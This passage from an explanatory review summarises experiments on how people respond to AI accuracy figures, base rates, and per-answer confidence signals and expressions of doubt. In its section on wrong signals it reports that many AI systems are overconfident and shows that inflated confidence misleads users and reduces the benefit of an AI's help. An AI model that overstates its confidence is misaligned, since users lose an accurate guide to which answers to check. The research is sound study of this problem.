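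Others may struggle with the counts themselves. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy frequency and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students one problem in each format. Natural frequencies mainly helped the students who were already good with numbers, which weakens the case for recommending the format to people who find numbers difficult.

Medical training doesn't reliably protect against these errors either. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites an earlier test in which 79% of 160 gynecologists got a breast cancer problem wrong. It argues that such errors come mainly from how people picture the problem, not from their arithmetic. One common error is mistaking the sensitivity for the predictive value. Another is *base rate neglect*, giving too little weight to how rare the condition is.

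Users can also be given this information as odds. Before the app examines a mole, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. The app is ten times as likely to flag a cancerous mole as a harmless one (90% against 9%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by ten gives the odds that a flagged mole is cancerous, which are 10 to 99, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio stays at ten whatever the base rate, so a user at higher risk could apply it to their own starting odds. But people seem to find odds harder to use than natural frequencies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with medical and psychology students, 36% worked out the predictive value correctly with natural frequencies and 22% with odds. Among the psychology students alone, there was no clear difference.

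### Do people consider base rates when an AI makes the diagnosis?

In most of these experiments, people solved written problems. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 UK adults, few with much medical or AI expertise, instead worked with a diagnostic AI to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Beforehand, they read that the cold was the most common human disease, that influenza was common, and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, they saw a list of symptoms and chose a diagnosis, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own.

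Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About 90% of the other tool's training cases were dengue, which is called *class imbalance*, so it diagnosed dengue too often. Accuracy can mislead here too, since this tool was right on 95% of its training cases but 73% of a test set where the three diseases were about equally common. The balanced tool was right on about 82% of that test set. For the experiment, the researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each tool so both would be right half the time.

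Participants relied less on the dengue-heavy tool than on the balanced one. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced tool and 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 58% of the time with the balanced tool and 75% with the dengue-heavy one.

The dengue-heavy tool still influenced them. Its advice raised their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by more than half, while the balanced tool's advice lowered those odds by about a fifth. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy tool also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, and those using the balanced tool became less likely to. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased AI can worsen people's own base rate neglect over time.

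They interpret the 12% figure as under-reliance, which is questionable because some of the apparent under-reliance may have been sensible. Dengue is so rare in Europe that nearly every positive verdict there would be a false alarm, so a participant who took the base rate seriously should have rejected nearly all of them. But dengue was far more common among the experiment's patients than it is in Europe, so participants who did this would have been marked wrong repeatedly.

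Other results suggest that many participants gave the base rate too little weight. Before seeing any advice, they chose dengue about 60% as often as a cold. Von Felten and colleagues see little base rate neglect in this, because participants did choose dengue less often. But 60% still seems too high for a disease with six local cases on a whole continent, although participants may have guessed that a study of dengue detection would include many dengue cases. They also chose influenza about as often as a cold, despite having read that colds were more common.

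The researchers asked participants to estimate the predictive value before and after each piece of advice, but didn't report the estimates. They also gave everyone the base rates mainly in words, to spare them any calculation. So the study can't show whether participants knew how often a dengue verdict was right, or whether a frequency tree would have helped them.

### What could an app put next to its verdict?

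Psychologists ask people to calculate the predictive value to learn how people reason, but an app's maker can do the calculation for users and show the result: "Out of every 100 moles that this app flags, about 9 are cancerous." For an unflagged mole, the app could display, "Out of every 1,000 moles that this app doesn't flag, about 1 is cancerous." Either sentence is no harder to read than any other single rate. The app could also let users tap to see the tree, in case they wonder how it can catch 90% of cancers and still be wrong about most of the moles it flags.

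Finding the right base rate is the difficult part. A company could follow up a sample of flagged and unflagged moles to learn how many were cancerous, but the average for all users would be too high for some people and too low for others. An app that asked about age and family history could show figures for people with similar answers, if the company had tested it on enough of them.

The maker of an AI-writing detector has a harder problem, because it can't know how many students in a given class used AI. It could instead show how reliable a flag would be at several levels of AI use. If the detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 1% of honest ones, about 99% of its flags are right in a class where half the essays are AI-written. The share of correct flags falls to about 80% if 5 in 100 essays are AI-written, and to about 45% if only 1 in 100 is. A teacher with good reason to think hardly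 anyone cheats should therefore be the most reluctant to accuse a student because of a flag.

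## What happens when people are told how accurate a system is?

A clear error rate is useful only if people act on it. Most researchers who have tested this gave people the system's overall accuracy instead and recorded how often they then took its advice. Stating the accuracy can change how much people rely on a system, but usually not by much, and people give the figure less weight once they learn how the system does on their own cases. In one experiment, people followed a system more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy.

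Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and tested mainly simple models that gave a yes-or-no verdict. The results may not carry over exactly to chatbots, whose long, fluent answers give users more to judge than a verdict and a number.

### Can any number act as an endorsement?

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews in their collection came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had invented the other half. A simple model could tell real from fake 87% of the time. The researchers showed different groups of 80 people different information alongside each review.

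| Shown with each review | People's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict, with the words that mattered most to the model highlighted | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

On their own, people did about as well as chance. Showing them the model's verdicts helped, and telling them its accuracy helped a good deal more. They still fell short of the roughly 87% they would have scored by copying every verdict.

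Lai and Tan then replaced the true figure with false ones of 70%, 60% and 50%. People followed the model a little less as the figure fell, but even those told "50%" followed it significantly more often than those who saw its verdict without a figure. A model that is right half the time on this task is no better than guessing, so the number can't have been a reason to follow it. People may have taken any figure as a sign that someone had tested the system. Highlighting random words in the reviews also made people follow the model more, which suggests that other irrelevant details can have a similar effect.

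People followed the model about 10% less when the statement of 50% accuracy continued "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" than when they saw the percentage alone. With the added explanation, their behavior did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen no figure.

In the health research, neither counts nor percentages have a consistent advantage, so there isn't a strong case for companies to replace percentages with counts. Lai and Tan also showed the count after the percentage, not in place of it, so people read the same fact twice, the second time in plainer words. Either the repetition or the word "correct" could have made the difference.

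A poor accuracy figure can make a system look better than no figure would, but this endorsement effect may not be general. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of fake reviews, found that an accuracy statement didn't significantly increase people's trust in a model's predictions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reported a much larger experiment on a different task. People followed a model about as often when they read that it was 60% or 70% accurate as when they read nothing about its accuracy. Only figures of 90% and 95% made them follow it more.

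### Does stated or observed accuracy matter more?

Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a stated accuracy still matters after people see how well the system does in practice. They asked 1,994 people in the US to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

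Some participants saw no accuracy figure, and the others read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores on a test set of 500 daters. All four models made the same predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment, so every participant received the same advice. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

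Before that screen, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Afterwards, it explained about 1.4%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. When the model got all of the first 20 dates right, people who had read "90%" continued to follow it more than those who had read "60%", but when it got only 11 right, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, 50% versus 90%. Observed accuracy affected reliance whichever figure people had read, but the stated figure also affected it, even among people whose model had been right 55% of the time.

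Some of this reaction is sensible. A system that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. It will get 11 or fewer right only about 6 times in 100,000. A score that low is strong evidence that the stated figure doesn't apply to the cases people are working on, so they were right to stop relying on it.

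When the model got 20 out of 20, people who had read that it was right 60% of the time still followed it less than the others did. They should have disregarded the 60% figure, because a system with that accuracy would get a perfect score only about 4 times in 100,000.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and also showed the model's confidence in each prediction. After the feedback screen, the observed accuracy generally had a larger effect than the stated accuracy on how often people followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that relying so heavily on 20 cases may be irrational.

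Their results also show how little a stated accuracy can change beliefs. Before the feedback screen, participants estimated the chance that each prediction was right. In the half of the experiment where the model then scored 55%, estimates from people who had read "90%" averaged only 2.7 points higher than those from people who had read "60%". The "90%" group switched to the model's answer 5.5 points more often. Participants could also go on the confidence scores, which may have weakened the effect of the stated accuracy.

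In both speed-dating studies, participants saw the model's "observed accuracy" only as a number on a screen and never learned which predictions were right. They gave more weight to this number, which came from the cases they had just done, than to the accuracy figure from an earlier test. This is another reason to give users a rate for their own kind of question, since they may be more likely to believe it.

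*How Accurate Does It Feel?*, described earlier, showed that people also form impressions of accuracy without being given a score. So did *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), which compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. People shifted their answers more towards those of the more accurate classifiers, and accuracy mattered more than how faithfully the explanations reflected how a classifier worked.

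Chatbot users rarely get feedback on whether an answer was correct, and they miss many of the errors, so a chatbot usually seems more accurate to them than it is. If their experience influences them more than a stated accuracy rate does, many users will come to believe the chatbot is more reliable than the company says.

### Do people ignore the number because they don't understand it?

People don't always follow a system, even when they are told it is highly accurate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, point out that in Yin and colleagues' work, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it in only about 80% of their final decisions, compared with about 75% when people were given no figure. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspected that people had trouble understanding accuracy percentages, so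 they tried explaining them with familiar comparisons.

In one study, 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications. They decided first alone and then again after seeing the system's advice, which was right in seven of the ten cases. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. The third read the same figure with one of three comparisons: the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

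Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the advice. They also didn't improve people's ability to accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. People who saw only the advice made the right final decision 54% of the time, compared with 55% for those who also saw the figure and 48% for those who saw a comparison. The drop in the comparison group was statistically significant. A follow-up study, in which 248 people each saw all three comparisons, also found that comparisons didn't lead to appropriate reliance.

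The lack of any effect from "75%" is less surprising given that Yin and colleagues found no change in reliance from figures of 60% and 70%. The experiment by He and colleagues also had only enough participants to detect a moderate effect. It is therefore good evidence that a middling accuracy figure doesn't do much, but it doesn't show that a figure of 95% would be equally ineffective.

It is also unclear whether the comparisons helped people understand the system. People who knew the subject of their comparison well reported a better understanding of the system than people who didn't know it well, but the group that saw comparisons didn't report better understanding overall than the other groups. He and colleagues asked people how well they understood the system but didn't test their understanding.

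Some comparisons were poor. One participant had no experience of French trains, and another distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system. Of the 57 people who gave negative feedback on the comparisons, 14 said that the percentage was clear enough already. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have lowered scores by drawing attention to the risk that the system was wrong, making people more willing to trust their own weaker judgment.

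### Do people know how accurate they are themselves?

He and colleagues' preferred explanation for people's reluctance to follow the system is that they overrate their own ability. A stated accuracy gives people only half of the comparison they need. On a yes-or-no question, if a person and a system disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that the system is right with probability a, the person is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is:

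a(1 − q) ÷ [a(1 − q) + q(1 − a)]

When a person and the system disagree, the system is more likely to be right if its accuracy is higher than the person's. In a small pilot of the loan task, 20 people working without advice were right 43% of the time. When someone with that score disagrees with a 75% accurate system, the system is right about 80% of the time. But if that person believes they are right 80% of the time, they will put the system's chance of being right in a disagreement at only 43% and keep their own answer. People can therefore understand what "75% accurate" means and still ignore good advice because they overestimate their own accuracy.

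Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After the feedback screen in their first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. If those people had been judging the model against its stated accuracy, they should have relied on it less. But only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so nearly everyone saw that it had done better than they had. Because the screen gave both scores at once, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from people learning their own scores.

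There was one exception in the second experiment. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% didn't start following it significantly more, even when they had scored below 55% themselves. Seeing the model fall short of its stated accuracy seems to have weakened the effect of seeing it outperform them.

Lai and Tan's results count against the idea that people generally overrate themselves. When they asked participants afterwards how many reviews they had judged correctly, about 40% guessed too low and only 18% too high. But these participants had little to help them tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had no obvious reason to feel confident. People may feel more capable of deciding on a loan or a second date.

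It is harder for people to compare their own ability with a chatbot's. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject has no answer of their own, so overrating their ability is unlikely to stop them from accepting the chatbot's answer. But it might make them too confident that they would notice a mistake.

### When does disclosure protect people from bad advice?

Telling people a system's accuracy should matter most when it differs from what they already expect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with advisers that were much worse than people assumed. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was genuine, then saw an AI's guess and chose between it and their own. They could win $3 if their final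 guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, but the model's age matters little here because the researchers chose the transcripts to create three advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. Half the participants were told the adviser's score before making their final choices. For the worst adviser, they read that the AI had been right in one of the five sets, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". This was unusually informative because it gave the AI's score on the same transcripts the participants were looking at.

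| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Switched to AI's guess: accuracy stated | Change in score after advice: accuracy hidden | Change in score after advice: accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% | 5 points worse | 0.4 points better |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 2 points worse | 2 points better |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About 10 points better | About 10 points better |

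People who weren't told the accuracy switched to the bad adviser's guesses nearly as often as to the good one's. Those who were told switched to the worst adviser's guesses about a third less often and avoided the loss that its advice caused in the other group. But they still took this AI's guess over their own on one transcript in seven, even though its 20% accuracy was worse than the 33% expected from random guessing.

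The benefit to their scores is also less certain than the change in their behavior. With the worst adviser, people who knew its accuracy ended up getting 25% of answers right, and people who didn't know it got 26%. Disclosure looks better in the table because the people who knew the accuracy had lower scores before they saw any advice. That gap was small enough to be due to chance, but it means the evidence for better decisions comes from comparing each group's final score with its starting score, not from comparing the two groups' final scores.

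People's expectations explain much of the pattern. Participants who hadn't learned the AI's accuracy thought, on average, that it had been right on three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. A figure of 20% or 40% was therefore lower than people expected, while 60% matched their expectations.

Telling people the good adviser's accuracy didn't help them make better use of it. Before seeing any advice, they were right on only about 37% of the transcripts it advised on, so always taking its guesses would have raised their score to 60%. But they scored 46% when they knew its accuracy and 48% when they didn't. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, so the AI would have seemed no better than they were. This supports He and colleagues' explanation more directly than He and colleagues' own experiment did, because Bhattacharya and colleagues measured people's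 confidence and paid them for reporting it accurately.

### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

The output of a generative AI tool depends partly on how well the user writes the request. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such a tool's errors. They showed 577 US adults ten requests for diagrams and the diagrams that an AI tool produced, controlling the results so that one, three or five were wrong. Participants guessed in advance whether each attempt would succeed, and afterwards saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

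They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the requests themselves. Each success earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, the researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who only wants to maximize their average earnings and thinks the tool has a 90% chance of success should bid 45 cents.

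| Errors in ten attempts | Bid if the same success rate continued | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less for a tool that had made more errors, but the differences were small. The worst version's success rate was 40 percentage points lower than the best version's, but the average bid was only 6 cents lower, which corresponds to a 12-point fall in the chance of success. People who had seen only one error bid far less than the tool's record seemed to justify. They may have doubted their ability to write a good request, expected the new diagrams to be harder or disliked the risk of losing money, so their low bids don't prove that they misjudged the tool. But those reasons apply to all three groups and don't obviously explain why such different records led to such similar bids.

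Everyone saw the tool's attempts as well as the percentage, so the experiment can't show what effect the percentage would have had alone. It does suggest that people can respond weakly to an error rate even when they have seen the errors.

Anthis and colleagues also had the tool make all its errors on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. They expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, as errors on easy sentences had in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, a clearer effect appeared among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors on simple diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than everyone else who had seen the same errors.

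Knowing which kind of diagram the tool got wrong was more useful for deciding when to use it than knowing how many it got wrong. Someone who noticed that all five errors were on complex diagrams could bid high for simple diagrams and little or nothing for complex ones, while someone who knew only that the tool failed half the time would have no reason to bid more for one diagram than another.

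## Does a confidence signal on each answer work better than an overall rate?

If 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong, a user who knows only the overall error rate of 10% can't tell which answers to check. A user with time to check 20 has to pick at random, and those 20 will include 2 of the errors on average. If the assistant marks 20 answers as doubtful and 8 of the 10 errors are among them, checking those 20 could catch 8 errors.

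The marked answers have an error rate of 40%, and the unmarked ones have a rate of 2.5%. With $50 at stake, the break-even error rate for checking is 4.2%, so only the marked answers are worth checking.

A *confidence signal* is a number, label or phrase attached to one answer that indicates how likely that answer is to be right. It helps users choose which answers to check only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If users are to weigh the signal against the stakes, it must also be well calibrated, meaning that the confidence shown matches how often such answers are right.

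People often respond to confidence signals in experiments, but their final answers don't always improve. One reason is that participants in most of these experiments couldn't check whether an answer was right. They could only choose between the AI's answer and their own, which was often worse.

### Do people follow an AI more when it is more confident?

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and what share of people with each characteristic earned more than that amount. After guessing, they could keep their own answer or use the prediction of a simple statistical model.

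Half the participants also read that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", with N taken from the model's confidence. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

People who weren't shown the model's confidence used its predictions about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it used the predictions significantly more when the model was over 80% confident. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to use a prediction before seeing it.

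But the figure didn't significantly improve people's final answers. Cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of the model's confidence. When they overruled a doubtful prediction, their own answer was usually no better. When the model was confident, they mostly agreed with it already.

Someone who could look up the person's income could use a low confidence figure to decide which cases to check. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether confidence signals help people who can check. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

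A confidence signal may have less influence when people also see an overall rate. That seems to have happened in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that each prediction's confidence affected trust less than the model's accuracy did. But an overall rate doesn't help people choose which answers to check, because it raises or lowers trust in every answer alike.

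### Is confidence clearer as a frequency?

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested four displays on 50 people, most of them young and well educated. Participants judged 15 skin images, 3 of melanoma and 12 of harmless moles. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of an image classifier that was right on 12 of the 15, and then gave a final answer. About a dozen people saw each display:

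- the verdict alone
- the verdict with the classifier's raw confidence, such as 82
- the verdict with a calibrated figure, such as 72, which better matched how often the classifier was right
- the verdict with the calibrated figure written as frequencies

People who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its verdict when its confidence was higher, but only in the group that saw confidence shown as frequencies. Cao and colleagues conclude that frequencies conveyed the AI's confidence better than percentages did. That would be notable, since the health research found no consistent advantage for frequencies over percentages.

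The problem is that the frequencies did not match what a calibrated confidence score means. For a mole that the AI called benign with 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. Given 100 images that each have a 72% chance of being benign, a calibrated AI would call all 100 benign, and 72 of them would be.

The 51 comes from 100 × 0.72 × 0.72, which is 51.8 and which the display rounded down. The paper's derivation assumes that the AI would call only 72 of the 100 images benign, and that 72% of those would actually be benign. That would describe an AI that chose each verdict at random, with a 72% chance of choosing "benign", and was right on only about 60 of the 100 images.

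A participant who divided 51 by 72 would get 71%, close to the intended figure. But one who noticed only "51" and "100" would think the AI was barely better than a coin toss. Squaring the confidence also exaggerates differences. Verdicts with 60% and 90% confidence would end with the numbers 36 and 81, a gap of 45 instead of 30.

The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the exaggerated gap, the extra number or the frequency format itself, so it isn't good evidence for a plain count such as "72 out of 100 verdicts like this one are right". The groups were also small, and people's habits varied widely, from never switching to the AI's verdict to always switching. Participants who saw frequencies didn't report understanding the AI's confidence any better than those who saw percentages.

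No display reduced over-reliance. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to its verdict 44% of the time with no confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with frequencies. Each figure comes from only 18 to 24 decisions, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The signal couldn't have helped much anyway, because it was poor at identifying errors. The classifier's raw confidence was 94%, 82% and 64% in its three wrong verdicts, and ranged from 76% to 100% in its correct ones. Only the wrong verdict at 64% fell below that range, and 88% of participants had made the same mistake before they saw it.

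The 94% error was a melanoma that the AI called benign. Before seeing that verdict, 86% of participants correctly judged the image to be cancer, but only 46% did afterwards. Calibration had lowered the AI's confidence in this verdict only to about 85%. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on 15 in 100 of the answers it gives with 85% confidence, and users can't tell from that figure which answers are wrong.

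### What happens when the signal is wrong?

Many AI systems are overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects users in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked people to identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a scripted AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.

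In the first experiment, 126 people practiced on ten photos without learning which answers were right. Afterwards, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized that its confidence didn't match its accuracy. They could hardly have done better without feedback, which chatbot users usually don't get either.

In the second experiment, another 126 people read beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and got feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then correctly identified the problem, but their results were hardly better.

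| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted: no help | Advice adopted: with explanation and feedback | Gain in accuracy: no help | Gain in accuracy: with explanation and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who learned that their AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although its accuracy was the same in every group. Li et al. suggest people judged the AI as they would an arrogant colleague.

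The explanation may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Participants who took the example literally would have corrected too far. A message that gave the actual gap might have worked better.

However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This could happen when people would otherwise ignore a system much more accurate than they are. But Li and colleagues found that inflated confidence reduced the benefit of an AI that was slightly more accurate than its users. Inflated confidence also makes it harder for users to tell which answers are worth checking.

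*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in a study of 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI, right on half the puzzles, labeled its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. People's scores rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the paper calls the label "calibrated" and by 2 points where it calls the label "miscalibrated".

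The paper counts a right answer with high confidence as "calibrated" and a wrong answer with high confidence as "miscalibrated". By the usual definition, even a well-calibrated system is wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The study instead compares labels that always match whether the answer is right with labels that never do, so the 20-point gain is closer to what a perfect signal could achieve than to what ordinary calibration would. Everyone also saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

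The study does show that reporting too little confidence can lead people to reject correct answers. When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, in most cases they accepted it if its confidence was labeled "high" and rejected it if its confidence was labeled "low". People who had started with the right answer usually kept it when the AI was wrong, but they were more likely to give it up when the AI's confidence was high.

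### Can people learn to correct a distorted signal?

People can learn how well a confidence figure predicts whether an answer is right if they find out each time whether it was. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for a second, then saw an AI's verdict on which color was most common and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The researchers had secretly shown equal numbers of dots in each color, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

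The AI was right half the time in all four groups. One group saw a standard confidence signal, and their best rule was to accept verdicts with more than 50% confidence. The best cut-off was 75% for the group that saw an overconfident signal and 25% for the group that saw an underconfident one. The last group saw a reversed signal, in which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Signal | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 trials |
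|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident signal as with the standard one. The reversed signal was much harder to use. In that group, 44% of people still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

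Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly their belief follows the stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how surprising the result was. A person can only learn the reversed signal if their w becomes negative.

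The researchers estimate that people started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, though individuals varied widely. Someone with those values would treat a stated 90% as about 89%, but a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 10% as 29%. If chatbot users start out the same way, they will put too much trust in low-confidence answers, which most need checking.

Chatbot users would probably learn more slowly than these participants, if they learned at all, because they rarely get immediate feedback and the signals available to them are weaker. In the experiment, someone who used the confidence figure perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. In Steyvers and colleagues' earlier study, the models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about three-quarters of the time. The distortion may also differ between topics or change when a company updates its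 model.

### What does "I'm not sure, but" do?

A chatbot can express doubt in its answer instead of displaying a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that half the answers were wrong. The results therefore show how people react to expressions of doubt, but not how reliable current assistants are. Participants could check the answers by opening the AI's sources or searching the internet.

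Two groups saw expressions of doubt on half the answers. One group saw first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
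| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with an AI that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The improvement seems to have come from people checking answers more often when they expressed doubt. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. The wording itself couldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had assigned the expressions of doubt at random. An answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

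Seeing the AI express doubt about some answers may also have made people more careful with the others. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. This suggests that part of the benefit came from a general reminder that the AI could be wrong, though the analysis was exploratory and the impersonal group showed no such difference.

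Random doubt would be less useful from a more accurate assistant. In the first-person group, it raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. If those figures held elsewhere, random doubt would lower people's overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about 26% of the time. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would need to express doubt mainly about its wrong answers for the doubt to help.

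Companies may also be reluctant to express doubt in the first person, the more effective wording, because it made people less willing to use the system. Those who saw it rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt expressed. Impersonal wording didn't have this effect.

### What do people think "85% confident" means?

The developers of a chatbot might intend "85% confident" to mean that 85 of 100 such answers are right. Users may have other ideas. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. The interviewees agreed that a confidence signal would be useful, and one said it could indicate "how much research I should put in myself". But they gave several accounts of what a confidence percentage measures:

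- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people moved between these meanings during a single interview. The confusion resembles the one over rain forecasts.

The last reading is the most dangerous because, as Warren and colleagues point out, a user who takes "85% confident" to mean "already verified" is likely to check less than one who takes it to mean "85% likely correct". The interviewee who took it to mean "already verified" said that high confidence would make checking unnecessary.

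A study of eight young people can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But their preference is a poor reason to choose percentages, because they understood the percentages so differently.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave the typical starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

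Some participants saw no signal, and some saw only icons for the chatbot's sources. The others saw high or low confidence shown as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence that accompanied the source icons. The researchers assigned both high and low confidence to right answers and to wrong ones.

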